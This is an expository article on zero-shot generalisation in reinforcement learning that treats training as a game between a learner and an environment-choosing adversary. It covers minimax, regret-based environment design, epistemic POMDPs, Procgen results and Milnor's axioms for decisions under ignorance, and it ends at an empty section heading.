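# Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning as a Game Between Learner and Environment

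## What are the learner, the environment and the game between them?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program to make sequences of decisions by trial and error. The program acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number that measures how good the result was. Training adjusts the program to increase the total of these numbers. Developers have used this approach for board games, robot control and, more recently, language models. The resulting programs can be brittle. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points to programs that did badly after slight changes to their surroundings, or when only the random seed that set the starting conditions changed.

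Researchers can study this brittleness with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on what someone else decides. They treat the environment as a second player that chooses where the learner has to perform, and they train the learner against those choices. One example, a learner that must find a goal in a maze, illustrates most of the vocabulary.

### One maze

The agent is the learner and decision maker, and the environment is everything outside it. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* counts anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, even a robot's own motors.

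At each time step the environment is in some **state**, which here consists of the agent's square, the layout of the walls and the position of the goal. The agent takes an **action**, such as a step north, south, east or west. The environment then passes to a new state and the agent receives a **reward**, which is a single number. For mazes the reward is often −1 for every step until the agent reaches the goal, which penalises longer routes. Another common choice is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise.

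The **transition probability** $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. On a dry floor, a step east always moves the agent one square east. On an icy floor, it might work nine times in ten and otherwise leave the agent where it was. These probabilities can depend only on the current state and action, which is called the Markov property. Earlier events can still matter, but the state has to record their effects. For example, if a door opens only after the agent has stepped on a switch, the state has to include whether the door is open. A **Markov decision process** consists of states, actions, rewards, transition probabilities and a rule for where the agent starts.

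A **policy**, written $\pi$, is the learner's rule for choosing actions from what it observes. The rule can involve chance, so $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a probability. One run through the maze is an episode, and the **return** is the total reward the policy collects in it, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a reward of 1 at the goal, reaching the goal at step 20 gives a return of about 0.82, and reaching it at step 60 gives about 0.55. The aim of training is to find a policy that maximises expected return.

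So far the agent sees everything, but a real agent usually sees only part of its environment, which might be just the few squares in front of it. The process is then **partially observable**, and describing it also requires a set of possible observations and a function that gives the observation for each state. Two corridors can look identical although the goal is to the left of one and to the right of the other, and an agent that uses only its current observation has to treat them alike. Memory helps, and Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent with an internal state that it updates after each observation and uses to choose the next action. Such an agent can work out during an episode what sort of maze it is in and adapt.

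### Many mazes

An agent that trains in a single maze can do very well by memorising a route, but that route is useless in the next maze. Discussing other mazes requires a description of mazes in general. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) supplied one that much later work has adopted, the "underspecified" decision process. It is a partially observable process with some parameters left free. In the maze, these are the positions of the walls and the goal. Fixing them all gives an ordinary partially observable process. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) follows the usual terminology in calling one fully specified environment a **level**. The **level space**, written $\Theta$, is the set of all levels.

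If each square of a ten-by-ten grid can be wall or floor, there are $2^{100}$ possible layouts, or about $10^{30}$, not counting goal positions. *PACE* (2026), a paper on choosing training levels, notes that the parameters can also be continuous. A learner can't train on every level, so training needs a way to choose among them. Dennis and colleagues introduced the term **unsupervised environment design** (UED) for making this choice automatically, in response to the current policy.

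Their definition allows the free parameters to change at every time step. In their example, the parameters are extra forces that push on a simulated robot from moment to moment. Kirk and colleagues use a narrower formalism, the contextual Markov decision process, in which the parameters stay fixed for the whole episode. This difference doesn't matter for a maze with fixed walls, but it does for an opponent who can push the robot in mid-stride.

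Levels can differ in almost any way. Korkmaz (2024), in *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposes classifying work on generalisation by which part of the decision process varies. For example, new paint on the walls changes the observations, ice on the floor changes the transition probabilities, and a second, more valuable goal changes the rewards.

### Training levels and test levels

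The **training distribution** gives the probability with which each level comes up in training, and the **test distribution** does the same for the levels on which researchers judge the finished policy. Procgen, a suite of video games whose levels a program generates from a seed number, shows the usual arrangement. In the standard protocol the learner trains for 25 million steps on a fixed set of 200 levels, and its test is the full distribution of levels. It gets no further training on the test levels, which makes this a measure of **zero-shot transfer**. (In older work "generalisation" often meant coping with unfamiliar states inside one and the same environment. Here it means coping with new levels.)

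The **generalisation gap** is the difference in expected return between the two:

$$\text{gap}(\pi) = R(\pi, \text{training levels}) - R(\pi, \text{test levels})$$

A small gap between training and test performance does not always mean a policy is good. Suppose one policy reaches the goal in 95% of the training mazes and 70% of the test mazes, while another moves at random and reaches it in 5% of each. The random policy has the smaller gap, although it solves far fewer mazes. The gap also shrinks if the test mazes happen to be easier. Kirk and colleagues recommend looking first at test performance, and using the gap to break ties or to reassure a user who cares more about avoiding surprises than about the highest average.

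The source of the test levels matters. Sometimes they are new draws from the training distribution. For example, the same generator might produce 200 mazes for training and then a fresh batch for the test. Procgen works this way, which matches the usual assumption in supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with known answers. Adding training levels is then an obvious remedy for poor generalisation, because a bigger sample represents the generator better.

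In other cases the test levels come from **a different distribution**. For example, a robot may train in simulation and then have to work in a real building, or a learner may train on mazes of randomly scattered blocks and be tested on a proper labyrinth. Random scattering rarely produces long continuous walls, so the learner could sample training mazes for a very long time without meeting anything like the test maze. Kirk and colleagues doubt that anyone could prove guarantees for this situation without further assumptions, since it is easy to construct sets of levels where experience of some is useless for the rest. They add that improving generalisation in one setting may worsen it in another. The game-theoretic approach assumes that the designer can name a level space wide enough to contain the levels that will matter, even without knowing how likely each one is.

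### The game

The learner picks a policy $\pi$. The **environment player** picks either a level $\theta$ from the level space or a probability distribution over levels. In the simplest case, the payoff is the expected return $U_\theta(\pi)$ of that policy on that level.

Dennis and colleagues write the environment player as a rule $\Lambda$ that takes in the current policy and gives out a distribution over levels, so the choice of levels can respond to what the learner does. It need not. In **domain randomisation**, which means training on random levels from a fixed and usually uniform distribution, the environment player makes the same move whatever the policy. At the hostile end is the opponent that *COvolve* (2026), a paper on policies and environments written by language models, presents as a simple example, an **adversary** that always picks the level with the lowest return:

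$$\Lambda(\pi) = \arg\min_{\theta \in \Theta} U_\theta(\pi)$$

*A Game-Theoretic Perspective of Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes an intermediate case, in which the adversary can shift the distribution of levels only within a fixed distance of the training distribution. When that distance is zero, the learner faces the distribution it trained on.

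A game is **zero-sum** if one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, as in the game against the return-minimising adversary. The designer can also reward the environment player for something else, and this choice matters a great deal. One notable alternative is **regret**, the best return achievable on a level minus the policy's return on that level.

A **pure strategy** is a single policy for the learner or a single level for the environment. A **mixed strategy** is a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies. A **best response** is a strategy that does as well as possible against the other player's strategy. A **Nash equilibrium** is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

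### A maze with two arms

*Game Theory, Alive* (Karlin and Peres, 2015) opens with a betting game in which one player hides one coin in the left hand or two coins in the right, and the other picks a hand. The same payoffs can be used in a maze. A corridor ends in a fork, the goal is out of sight down one arm, and the agent has time to search only one. The goal is worth 1 if it is on the left and 2 if it is on the right.

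| Learner's return | Goal on the left | Goal on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Search left | 1 | 0 |
| Search right | 0 | 2 |

If each player must commit to a single option, the learner can guarantee itself a payoff of only 0, because whichever arm it picks may be empty. The environment player can hold the learner to at most 1 by putting the goal on the left. With best play on both sides, the learner therefore gets 0 if it moves first and 1 if it moves second.

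Suppose both players can randomise. If the learner searches left with probability $x$, its expected return is $x$ when the goal is on the left and $2(1-x)$ when it is on the right. Raising $x$ increases the first and decreases the second, so the lower of the two is highest where they are equal, at $x = 2/3$. The learner then expects 2/3 wherever the goal is. By the same arithmetic, the environment player puts the goal on the left with probability 2/3, and the learner then expects 2/3 whichever arm it searches. There is no longer a gap, and this pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium.

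John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this always happens in finite two-player zero-sum games. His **minimax theorem** concerns the most the learner can guarantee itself and the least to which the environment player can hold it. When both may use mixed strategies, the two amounts are equal:

$$\max_{x} \min_{y} U(x, y) = \min_{y} \max_{x} U(x, y)$$

Here $x$ is a distribution over policies, $y$ is a distribution over levels and $U$ is the learner's expected return. The number that both sides equal is the value of the game, which is 2/3 in the example. *2-Player Zero-Sum Games and the Minimax Theorem* (Etessami, 2026) gives a short proof that starts from an equilibrium, where the learner's expected return is $v$. The environment player cannot lower this return by switching strategy, so the learner's strategy earns at least $v$ on every level, and the left-hand side is at least $v$. The learner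 cannot raise it by switching either, so the environment player's strategy holds every policy to at most $v$, and the right-hand side is at most $v$. The left-hand side also cannot exceed the right, because the learner cannot guarantee itself more than the environment player can hold it to. Both sides therefore equal $v$.

Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that an equilibrium exists for any finite number of players with finitely many options each. He also noted that in the two-player zero-sum case, each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium, so it doesn't matter here which one the learner ends up in.

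The answer depends on what the agent can see. If the goal were visible from the fork, the learner would have a third policy, walking to wherever the goal is, which earns 1 or 2. The environment player would always choose left, the value would rise to 1, and neither player would need to randomise. In this maze, randomising helps only because the learner cannot tell which level it is in.

Finiteness also matters, because zero-sum games with infinitely many options can lack a value, and the weights of a neural network vary continuously. Even in a finite game, standard methods for computing the equilibrium require writing out the payoff table, which is infeasible with $2^{100}$ columns.

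### An opponent without intentions

Real environments have no goals, so a warehouse does not rearrange its shelves to make a robot fail. Etessami raises this problem with cautious play by asking students, "What if you were convinced your opponent is an idiot?" Decision theorists have long faced this problem. Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) compared criteria for playing against an opponent with no goals, and "nature" in the title is a way of talking about ignorance. The environment player in reinforcement learning is likewise a device for choosing tests, and the question is when it helps.

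In the two-armed maze, domain randomisation puts the goal on each side half the time. Searching left earns 0.5 on average and searching right earns 1, so training produces a policy that always goes right. If the real mazes are also split evenly, that policy is the best available, and the equilibrium policy earns 2/3, a third less. If the real goals are all on the left, the policy that always goes right earns 0 and the equilibrium policy still earns 2/3. The game is therefore for designers who don't know the test distribution, since those who do should train on it.

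Its protection covers only the levels in the level space. If the real maze has a third arm that no training level contained, the figure of 2/3 does not apply. The protection also depends on training finding the equilibrium. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) guarantees that the learner can solve every solvable level only under this condition, and Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, proved that no adjustment process meeting a few basic requirements reaches equilibrium in every game.

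A hard test can also be useless. If a level's goal is completely walled off, an adversary that minimises return can pick that level every time. Every policy gets a return of 0 there, so the level provides no signal for choosing between policies.

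## Why do learned policies fail in new environments?

Researchers long tested reinforcement learning agents in the same environments they trained them in, so poor generalisation often went unnoticed. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) trained and tested agents on separate sets of levels in CoinRun, a platform game whose levels come from a generator. The character starts at the left end of a level, and the only reward is for collecting a coin at the right end. Touching an obstacle is fatal.

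They trained each policy for 256 million steps on a set of 100 to 16,000 levels, then tested it on new levels from the same generator. They did the same with larger sets of random mazes, up to 25 squares wide, in which the agent sees only the nine-by-nine patch around it. The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

| Training levels | CoinRun, training | CoinRun, test | Mazes, training | Mazes, test |
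|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | – | – |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 98.6 | 97.7 |

After training on 100 CoinRun levels, the policy solved practically all of them but only two thirds of the new ones. The gap had nearly closed at 4,000 levels. The mazes needed about 64,000, which is a lot of practice for a task that looks simple to a person. These figures come from the better of two neural networks, and the smaller one still failed on about one new CoinRun level in eight after training on 16,000. (A failure in these counts can be a blunder or the competent pursuit of some other goal, which is a different problem.)

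*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the measurements to the 16 games of Procgen. Policies overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and test scores took as many as 10,000 levels. Past a certain size, larger training sets often improved scores on the training levels too, whereas in supervised learning training performance usually falls as the training set grows. Cobbe and colleagues attributed this to an accidental curriculum, in which practice on some levels helps with others. They also trained policies on levels that always came in the same order. These policies became competent at the first several levels, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game.

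Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, compared policies on eight Procgen games with an agent that presses buttons at random, a baseline that most earlier work left out. The policies were trained on 200 levels with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that adjusts the policy in small steps. In heist, a game of locks and keys, policies trained for 25 million steps completed 69% of the training levels but only 30% of new ones, compared with 32% of new ones for random play. The computing budget was small, but Keshari notes that the original Procgen results for heist were also close to chance.

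Language models that act as agents also improve much more in the environment they train in than in others. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained small models in one of five text environments, including a simulated web shop and a simulated household, and tested them in all five. Their 7-billion-parameter model gained 41 points on average in the environment it trained in and about 3 in the others. Training in a grid world cut its web-shop score from 28.6 to 10.3. Transfer within an environment was much better. Training on only the easy web-shop tasks raised the score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

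Adding training environments doesn't automatically help. In *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026), training a small language model in 50 environments raised its average score from 49.2 to 50.2, and training it in 300 raised the score only to 50.4. Chaining the same 300 environments into composite tasks raised the score to 51.9.

### Overfitting to one opponent

In this game, a fixed set of training levels is an opponent that always plays the same mixed strategy. Training pushes the policy towards a best response to that opponent, but a best response to one opponent can do very badly against another. In the two-armed maze, always searching left is a best response to the equilibrium opponent, but it earns nothing if the goal is always on the right.

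*Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?* (Raghu, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) studies this problem in a board game with a known perfect strategy. An attacker has pieces on rows numbered 0 to $K$ and tries to get one to row $K$. Each turn, the attacker divides the pieces into two sets, the defender destroys one set, and every piece in the other moves up a row.

If the defender chose at random, a piece on row $i$ would reach the top with probability $2^{-(K-i)}$. Adding up these chances gives the **potential** of a position, where $n_i$ is the number of pieces on row $i$:

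$$\phi = \sum_{i=0}^{K} n_i \, 2^{-(K-i)}$$

A defender who always destroys the set with the higher potential wins every game that starts with a potential below 1. The surviving set has at most half of the total, and moving up a row doubles its potential, so the total stays below 1. A piece on the top row would count for 1 by itself, so no piece can get there. For example, take $K = 3$, with four pieces on row 0 and one on row 1. The four count for 1/8 each, or 1/2 together, and the single piece counts for 1/4, so the defender should destroy the four. If the defender destroys the single piece instead, the four move up to row 1, where their total potential is 1, and the attacker can then force a win.

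Raghu and colleagues trained defenders against an optimal attacker, which makes the two sets as equal as possible. The starting potential was 0.95, and $K$ was 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25. They then tested the defenders against an attacker that puts 10% to 40% of the potential in the smaller set. This attacker is weaker in theory, but the defenders' results settled at a significantly lower level against it than against the training attacker.

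A defender that meets only near-equal splits gets no practice with lopsided ones, which probably explains the result. Some errors were basic. When one set contained a single piece and the other was empty, trained defenders sometimes destroyed the empty set, and did so more often on boards with more rows.

This failure casts some doubt on the idea of training against the hardest possible opponent. The perfect strategy beats every attacker from these starting positions, but training against the optimal attacker did not reliably find it. When Raghu and colleagues trained the attacker alongside the defender, the defenders did noticeably better, over eight random seeds, against the lopsided attacker, which they had not faced in training. This is only one small game, but the result suggests that a defender can learn more from an opponent that changes during training than from a fixed one, even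 if the fixed one plays perfectly.

### Something hidden in a fully visible maze

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) offers a different explanation, starting with a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and has to pick the right label from ten. A wrong guess gives a reward of -1, and the agent guesses again at the same picture, up to 20 times. A right guess gives a reward of 0 and ends the episode.

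In one experiment, a policy was trained to label 10,000 pictures with a standard algorithm that learns to pick the action with the highest expected return. The policy always gave the same label to a given picture, which is ideal on the training pictures because that label is right. On a new picture, it either succeeded at once or repeated the same wrong answer until time ran out. Two simple changes, guessing at random after a first mistake or ruling out each wrong label and trying the next most likely, gave better results on new pictures without affecting training performance.

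Suppose two policies are equally good at recognising clothes, and each gets its first guess right for nine pictures in ten. If one of them repeats its mistakes, its return is −20 on the tenth picture, so its average is −2. If the other never repeats a wrong label, it makes at most nine wrong guesses on that picture, so its average is −0.9 at worst.

*Why generalization in RL is difficult* (Ghosh, 2021), a plain-language account of the work, describes how the same thing can happen in a maze. The agent sees the whole maze from above, and its policy takes whichever step looks most likely to lie on the shortest path. In a new maze, that step can run into a wall. The picture then stays the same, so the policy repeats the step and the agent stays there until the episode ends.

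Such a maze can be called partially observable even though the agent sees every wall, because the agent doesn't know the correct rule for getting from the picture to the right action. Many rules fit the 200 training mazes perfectly but lead to different actions in the next one, and neither the training data nor the picture shows which rule is correct.

Ghosh and colleagues turn this into a decision problem that they call the **epistemic POMDP**. ("Epistemic" refers to uncertainty that comes from limited knowledge, and a POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process.) It has the following steps:

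1. Start with a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible worlds. A world $M$ is bigger than a level, because it fixes how every level works, including the ones not yet seen. In the guessing game, it is a complete assignment of labels to pictures.
2. Update the prior on the training data $D$. The result is the posterior $P(M \mid D)$, which gives weight only to worlds that fit the data.
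3. At the start of each episode, draw a world from the posterior and keep it until the episode ends.
4. Show the agent the ordinary state, but not which world it is in.

The expected return of a policy $\pi$ in this problem is

$$U^{\text{epistemic}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\big[U_M(\pi)\big]$$

If the real world is drawn from the prior, this number equals the expected return at test time. The best policy for new levels is therefore the best policy for the epistemic POMDP, and it often differs from the best policy for the training levels.

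The best policy for an unfamiliar environment generally needs memory, because what has happened so far in the episode is evidence about which environment the agent is in. Without memory, the best policy is often random. Suppose an agent must guess what a picture shows until it is right, and the picture is a T-shirt with probability 0.9 and a coat with probability 0.1. A memoryless policy that always guesses "T-shirt" never finishes when the answer is "coat". Ghosh and colleagues show that the best memoryless policy guesses each label in proportion to the square root of its probability, so it guesses "T-shirt" 75% of the time and "coat" 25%. It makes 0.6 wrong guesses on average, compared with 1.0 for guessing in proportion to the probabilities themselves. A policy with memory averages only 0.1, because it switches after one mistake.

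This may be why noise in training often helps. In the CoinRun experiments, Cobbe and colleagues found that making the agent's actions more random improved test results more than remedies from supervised learning such as altering the training images. But randomness should go where the training data leave real doubt, because the same amount everywhere can do serious harm. In a maze that forks 20 times, with the goal at either the far left or the far right end, the best memoryless policy tosses a coin at the first fork and then keeps going the same way. A policy that strays 5% of the time at each of the other 19 forks gets through them all without straying only 38% of the time, and its chances shrink with each added fork.

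Nobody can compute the full posterior for a video game, so Ghosh and colleagues built an approximation called LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP). It draws four overlapping samples from the training levels and trains one policy on each with PPO. The combined policy gives each action the highest probability that any of the four assigns it, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Training also penalises each policy for differing from the combined one. The four policies can agree on an action when the training levels clearly favour it; otherwise, the combined policy spreads probability over several actions.

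With 200 training levels, LEEP had clearly higher test returns than PPO in three Procgen games (maze, heist and dodgeball) and matched it in a fourth, bigfish. With only 50 maze levels, PPO's test return fell during training to below that of the random policy it started from, and LEEP avoided this. An ensemble of four policies trained without LEEP's penalty beat PPO but not LEEP, so the ensemble accounts for only part of the improvement. LEEP is still a crude approximation that uses only four samples from the posterior.

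Later results give this explanation mixed but fairly good support. Keshari tested the same trained policies both by sampling actions from the policy's probabilities and by always taking the most probable action. On new levels of miner, a digging game, sampling scored 5.9, random play scored 1.2, and always taking the most probable action scored 0.6. A policy that keeps repeating a mistake would produce this pattern, although Keshari did not isolate the cause. In fruitbot, however, always taking the most probable action worked better than sampling.

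*Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) provides evidence from imitation learning, in which a policy copies recorded demonstrations. Some experts were denied information, so they had to explore. On the 200 training levels of maze and heist, copying them worked about as well as copying ordinary experts. On new levels, the policy that copied the explorers kept improving with training, while the score of the policy that copied ordinary experts fell slightly.

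### Levels that need different policies

In the guessing game, a policy that knew every label would be best on every picture, but some collections of levels have no policy that is best on all of them. In *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Irpan and Song (2019) propose that a test of generalisation should have a single policy that is optimal on all the training and test levels, which they call the **principle of unchanged optimality**. Levels that differ only in their wall textures satisfy this principle, because the best route stays the same.

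A learned policy can fail when the physics changes in ways it can't observe. A simulated robot typically observes the positions and velocities of its joints. Gravity affects how those velocities change, but a single observation doesn't reveal how strong it is. A policy without memory therefore has to respond to the same observation in the same way under weak and strong gravity, although the best actions differ. The policy with the highest average return across different strengths of gravity is a compromise, and may not be the best for any particular one.

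Extra training levels make a good common policy easier to find if one exists, but otherwise they only pull the learner towards a compromise. Irpan and Song accept that this compromise may be good enough for someone who wants a robust policy more than a perfect one. The possible lack of a good common policy also complicates theory, because many analyses assume that training finds an optimum for the training levels and then examine how well it carries over. With only a handful of levels, that optimum may consist of tricks that work only on those levels.

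The remedy is to give the policy the information it needs. The designer can add the strength of gravity to the observation, although this is rarely practical outside a simulator, or train a separate model to estimate it from recent movements. A policy with memory can also infer it. Irpan and Song cite earlier robotics research in which a policy trained under varying physics came to encode the physical parameters in its internal state. But memory can't help with the first few moves, which is a problem when an early choice is irreversible, as in T-shaped mazes that look alike until the agent has picked an arm.

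### A random draw or a deliberate choice

The epistemic POMDP and the game against an adversary both model a learner that doesn't know which world it will face. In the epistemic POMDP, which is Bayesian, the world is drawn from the posterior regardless of the policy, while the adversary picks the world that is worst for the policy.

Bayesian and cautious policies differ when a disaster is possible but unlikely. In an example adapted from the proofs of Ghosh and colleagues, an agent can press a switch or leave it alone at each step. Leaving it alone gives a reward of 0. Pressing gives a reward of 1 in world A and −50 in world B, which has a posterior probability of 1%. Pressing at every step gives an average reward of 0.49 per step, so a Bayesian agent without memory presses. The cautious policy never presses, because an adversary would pick world B.

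If a press in world B loses 200, pressing at every step loses about 1 per step on average. The memoryless Bayesian agent now leaves the switch alone too, even though pressing is right in 99% of cases. An agent with memory should press once, then continue only if it is in world A. With a discount factor of 0.99, this strategy has an expected return of 97. The adversarial reading still rules it out, because the first press loses 200 in the worst case. So a Bayesian learner will risk a loss to gain information when the odds are good, while a learner that maximises its worst-case return may never experiment.

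The Bayesian and adversarial settings also differ in whether the agent needs to randomise. A Bayesian agent with full memory never does, because against a fixed posterior some deterministic policy is always at least as good. Against an adversary, an agent may need to randomise even with full memory. In the two-armed maze, for example, it has to randomise because it gets only one search and has nothing to remember.

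The minimax theorem connects the two readings. The equilibrium policy in that maze is also a best response to the belief that the goal is on the left with probability 2/3. This is the least favourable belief, the one that minimises the best policy's expected return. A designer who trains against an adversary is in effect choosing this belief over one based on the data.

The two accounts also lead to different predictions. On the Bayesian account, every new training level rules out some of the possible worlds, so the gap should shrink as levels from the same source accumulate. The CoinRun and Procgen curves fit this well. On the adversarial account, the gap depends more on which situations the training opponent produces than on how many. The results for the board-game defenders fit this account better, since more games against the same attacker would have contained the same near-equal splits.

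The Bayesian guarantee depends on the real world being a draw from the prior, an assumption that is hard to defend when a robot leaves its simulator. The adversarial approach needs no prior, but it can give up a lot of average return to guard against something that almost never happens.

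## What should the environment player aim for?

A designer who wants to train a policy against its worst level first has to decide what "worst" means. It could be the level where the policy's return is lowest, or the level where its return falls furthest below the best return possible on that level. The designer could also draw levels at random instead of looking for the worst one. Each of these choices matches a rule that decision theorists had proposed by the 1950s for **decisions under ignorance**, which are choices made without knowing how likely the possible circumstances are.

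### Three rules and three policies

Suppose a learner can use one of three policies, and the level space contains three levels. The policies earn these returns:

| Policy | Level A | Level B | Level C | Mean return | Lowest return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| P2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| P3 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 3.67 | 0 | 3 |

The **equal-weights rule** treats every level as equally likely and selects the policy with the highest mean return, which is P1. Decision theorists often name the rule after Laplace, but *Games and Decisions* (Luce and Raiffa, 1957) credits Jacob Bernoulli with the underlying principle that events should be treated as equally probable when there is no evidence that one is more likely than another. Domain randomisation with a uniform distribution applies this rule to training.

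The statistician Abraham Wald proposed **maximin return** in the 1940s. It selects the policy whose lowest return is highest:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\theta \in \Theta} U_\theta(\pi)$$

Here that is P2, which earns 3 on every level. In training, the environment player is an adversary that looks for the level where the learner's return is lowest.

**Minimax regret**, which Sinn (1980) traces to Niehans in 1948 and Savage in 1951, compares each return with the best return achievable on the same level:

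$$\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} U_\theta(\pi') - U_\theta(\pi), \qquad \min_{\pi} \max_{\theta \in \Theta} \text{Regret}_\theta(\pi)$$

The best returns on levels A, B and C are 10, 4 and 3. P1 therefore has regrets of 0, 4 and 1, P2 has 7, 1 and 0, and P3 has 3, 0 and 3. The rule selects P3 because its largest regret is 3, compared with 4 for P1 and 7 for P2. In training, the environment player looks for the level with the highest regret.

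Three reasonable rules therefore select three different policies from the same nine numbers. Dennis and colleagues matched these decision rules to training methods and proved a much more general result. For every ranking of deterministic policies in a finite problem that meets two mild conditions, there is an environment player that reproduces it. First, if policy A's worst return is higher than policy B's best, the ranking must place A above B. Second, if two policies always earn the same fixed return, the ranking must treat them as equal.

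The proof relies on the fact that the environment player can answer different policies with different levels. It can give P1 any average return from 0 to 10 and P3 any from 0 to 7, while P2 always gets 3. It can rank P3 first and P1 last by answering P3 with level A and P1 with level B. Choosing an environment player in this broad sense is therefore the same as choosing a decision rule.

### Mixing the policies

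A learner that draws a policy at random for each episode can reduce its largest expected regret from 3 to about 1.89. Suppose it plays P1, P2 and P3 with probabilities $x$, $y$ and $z$. Its expected regrets are:

$$\text{A: } 7y + 3z \qquad\quad \text{B: } 4x + y \qquad\quad \text{C: } x + 3z$$

Setting A equal to C gives $x = 7y$, and setting B equal to A then gives $z = 22y/3$. Since the probabilities add up to 1, they are 21/46, 3/46 and 22/46. The same method gives the regret-seeking opponent's probabilities for levels A, B and C, which are 10/46, 17/46 and 19/46. Both sets of figures are easy to check:

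| Level | Expected regret of the learner's mixture | Policy | Expected regret against the opponent's mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (21×0 + 3×7 + 22×3)/46 = 87/46 | P1 | (10×0 + 17×4 + 19×1)/46 = 87/46 |
| B | (21×4 + 3×1 + 22×0)/46 = 87/46 | P2 | (10×7 + 17×1 + 19×0)/46 = 87/46 |
| C | (21×1 + 3×0 + 22×3)/46 = 87/46 | P3 | (10×3 + 17×0 + 19×3)/46 = 87/46 |

The learner's mixture has an expected regret of 87/46 on every level, so the opponent cannot raise it. Every policy has an expected regret of 87/46 against the opponent's mixture, so the learner cannot lower it. The two mixtures are therefore a Nash equilibrium.

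The learner's mixture earns 8.11, 2.11 and 1.11 on the three levels. Its mean of 3.78 is slightly below P1's 4, and its lowest return is well below P2's 3. Mixing doesn't help under the other two rules. A mixture's mean return is an average of the policies' means, so it can't exceed P1's 4. No policy earns more than 3 on level C, so P2 already guarantees as much as any mixture could.

### Milnor's axioms

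Milnor approached the choice from the other end, by listing properties that a good rule should have and working out which rules have them. Luce and Raiffa reproduce his ten axioms. All three rules meet most of them. For example, they all ignore the labels on policies and levels, and they all prefer a policy that does better on every level. Three axioms separate them:

- Column duplication: adding a copy of an existing level does not change the ranking of the policies.
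- Column linearity: adding the same amount to every policy's return on one level does not change the ranking.
- Row adjunction: adding a new policy does not change the ranking of the old ones. This is usually called the **independence of irrelevant alternatives**.

Small changes to the payoff table, with no mixing allowed, show that each rule breaks one of these axioms:

| Change | Equal weights | Maximin return | Minimax regret |
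|---|---|---|---|
| None | P1 | P2 | P3 |
| Add a copy of level B | **P3** | P2 | P3 |
| Add 4 to every return on level C | P1 | **P3** | P3 |
| Add a policy P4 that earns 0, 0 and 6 | P1 | P2 | **P1** |

No rule can satisfy every condition on Milnor's list. He proved that equal weights is the only rule that satisfies row adjunction and column linearity, ranks policies consistently, does not depend on labels, and ranks one policy above another if it is better everywhere. However, equal weights violates column duplication, which is also on the list.

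Duplicate levels are a practical problem for domain randomisation. The maze generator of Dennis and colleagues places up to 50 wall blocks one at a time and ignores any block that lands on an occupied square. Many sequences of placements build the same maze, and some mazes can be built in more ways than others. Choosing each placement uniformly would therefore give mazes unequal weights that depend on the generator's design.

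Critics of minimax regret focus on its violation of row adjunction, the principle that adding an option should not change the ranking of the existing ones. Adding P4 raises the best return on level C from 3 to 6, which raises P3's largest regret to 6 and leaves P1's at 4. The rule therefore switches from P3 to P1, even though nobody would choose P4, whose largest regret is 10. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) describes such failures as very widespread. In training, giving the agent a new ability that helps on only one level could change which of the old policies counts as best.

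A new option can justify changing one's mind if it carries information. Luce and Raiffa describe a diner who orders salmon in an unfamiliar restaurant, then hears that the kitchen also serves snails and frog's legs. He hates both, but he switches to steak because such dishes suggest a good kitchen. P4 provides no such information about which level will come up. Luce and Raiffa also consider comparing options only two at a time, so that a third can't affect the result. But the results can form a cycle, as in their example where the first option beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first.

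Decision theorists disagree about how much this matters. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), a review of decision criteria, finds the axiomatic arguments against both minimax regret and equal weights convincing. It prefers Hurwicz's rule, which scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) argues that breaking this axiom is not a sound reason to dismiss minimax regret. *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) even treats such violations as the behaviour that reveals ambiguity, meaning uncertainty without known probabilities.

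Minimax regret does satisfy a weaker axiom. Roughly, adding an option that is not strictly the best in any circumstances does not change the choice among the old ones. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses this axiom in deriving a regret rule. The objection probably matters less in reinforcement learning, because the agent's possible actions and the design of its network usually fix the available policies before training starts.

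### Levels that no policy can solve

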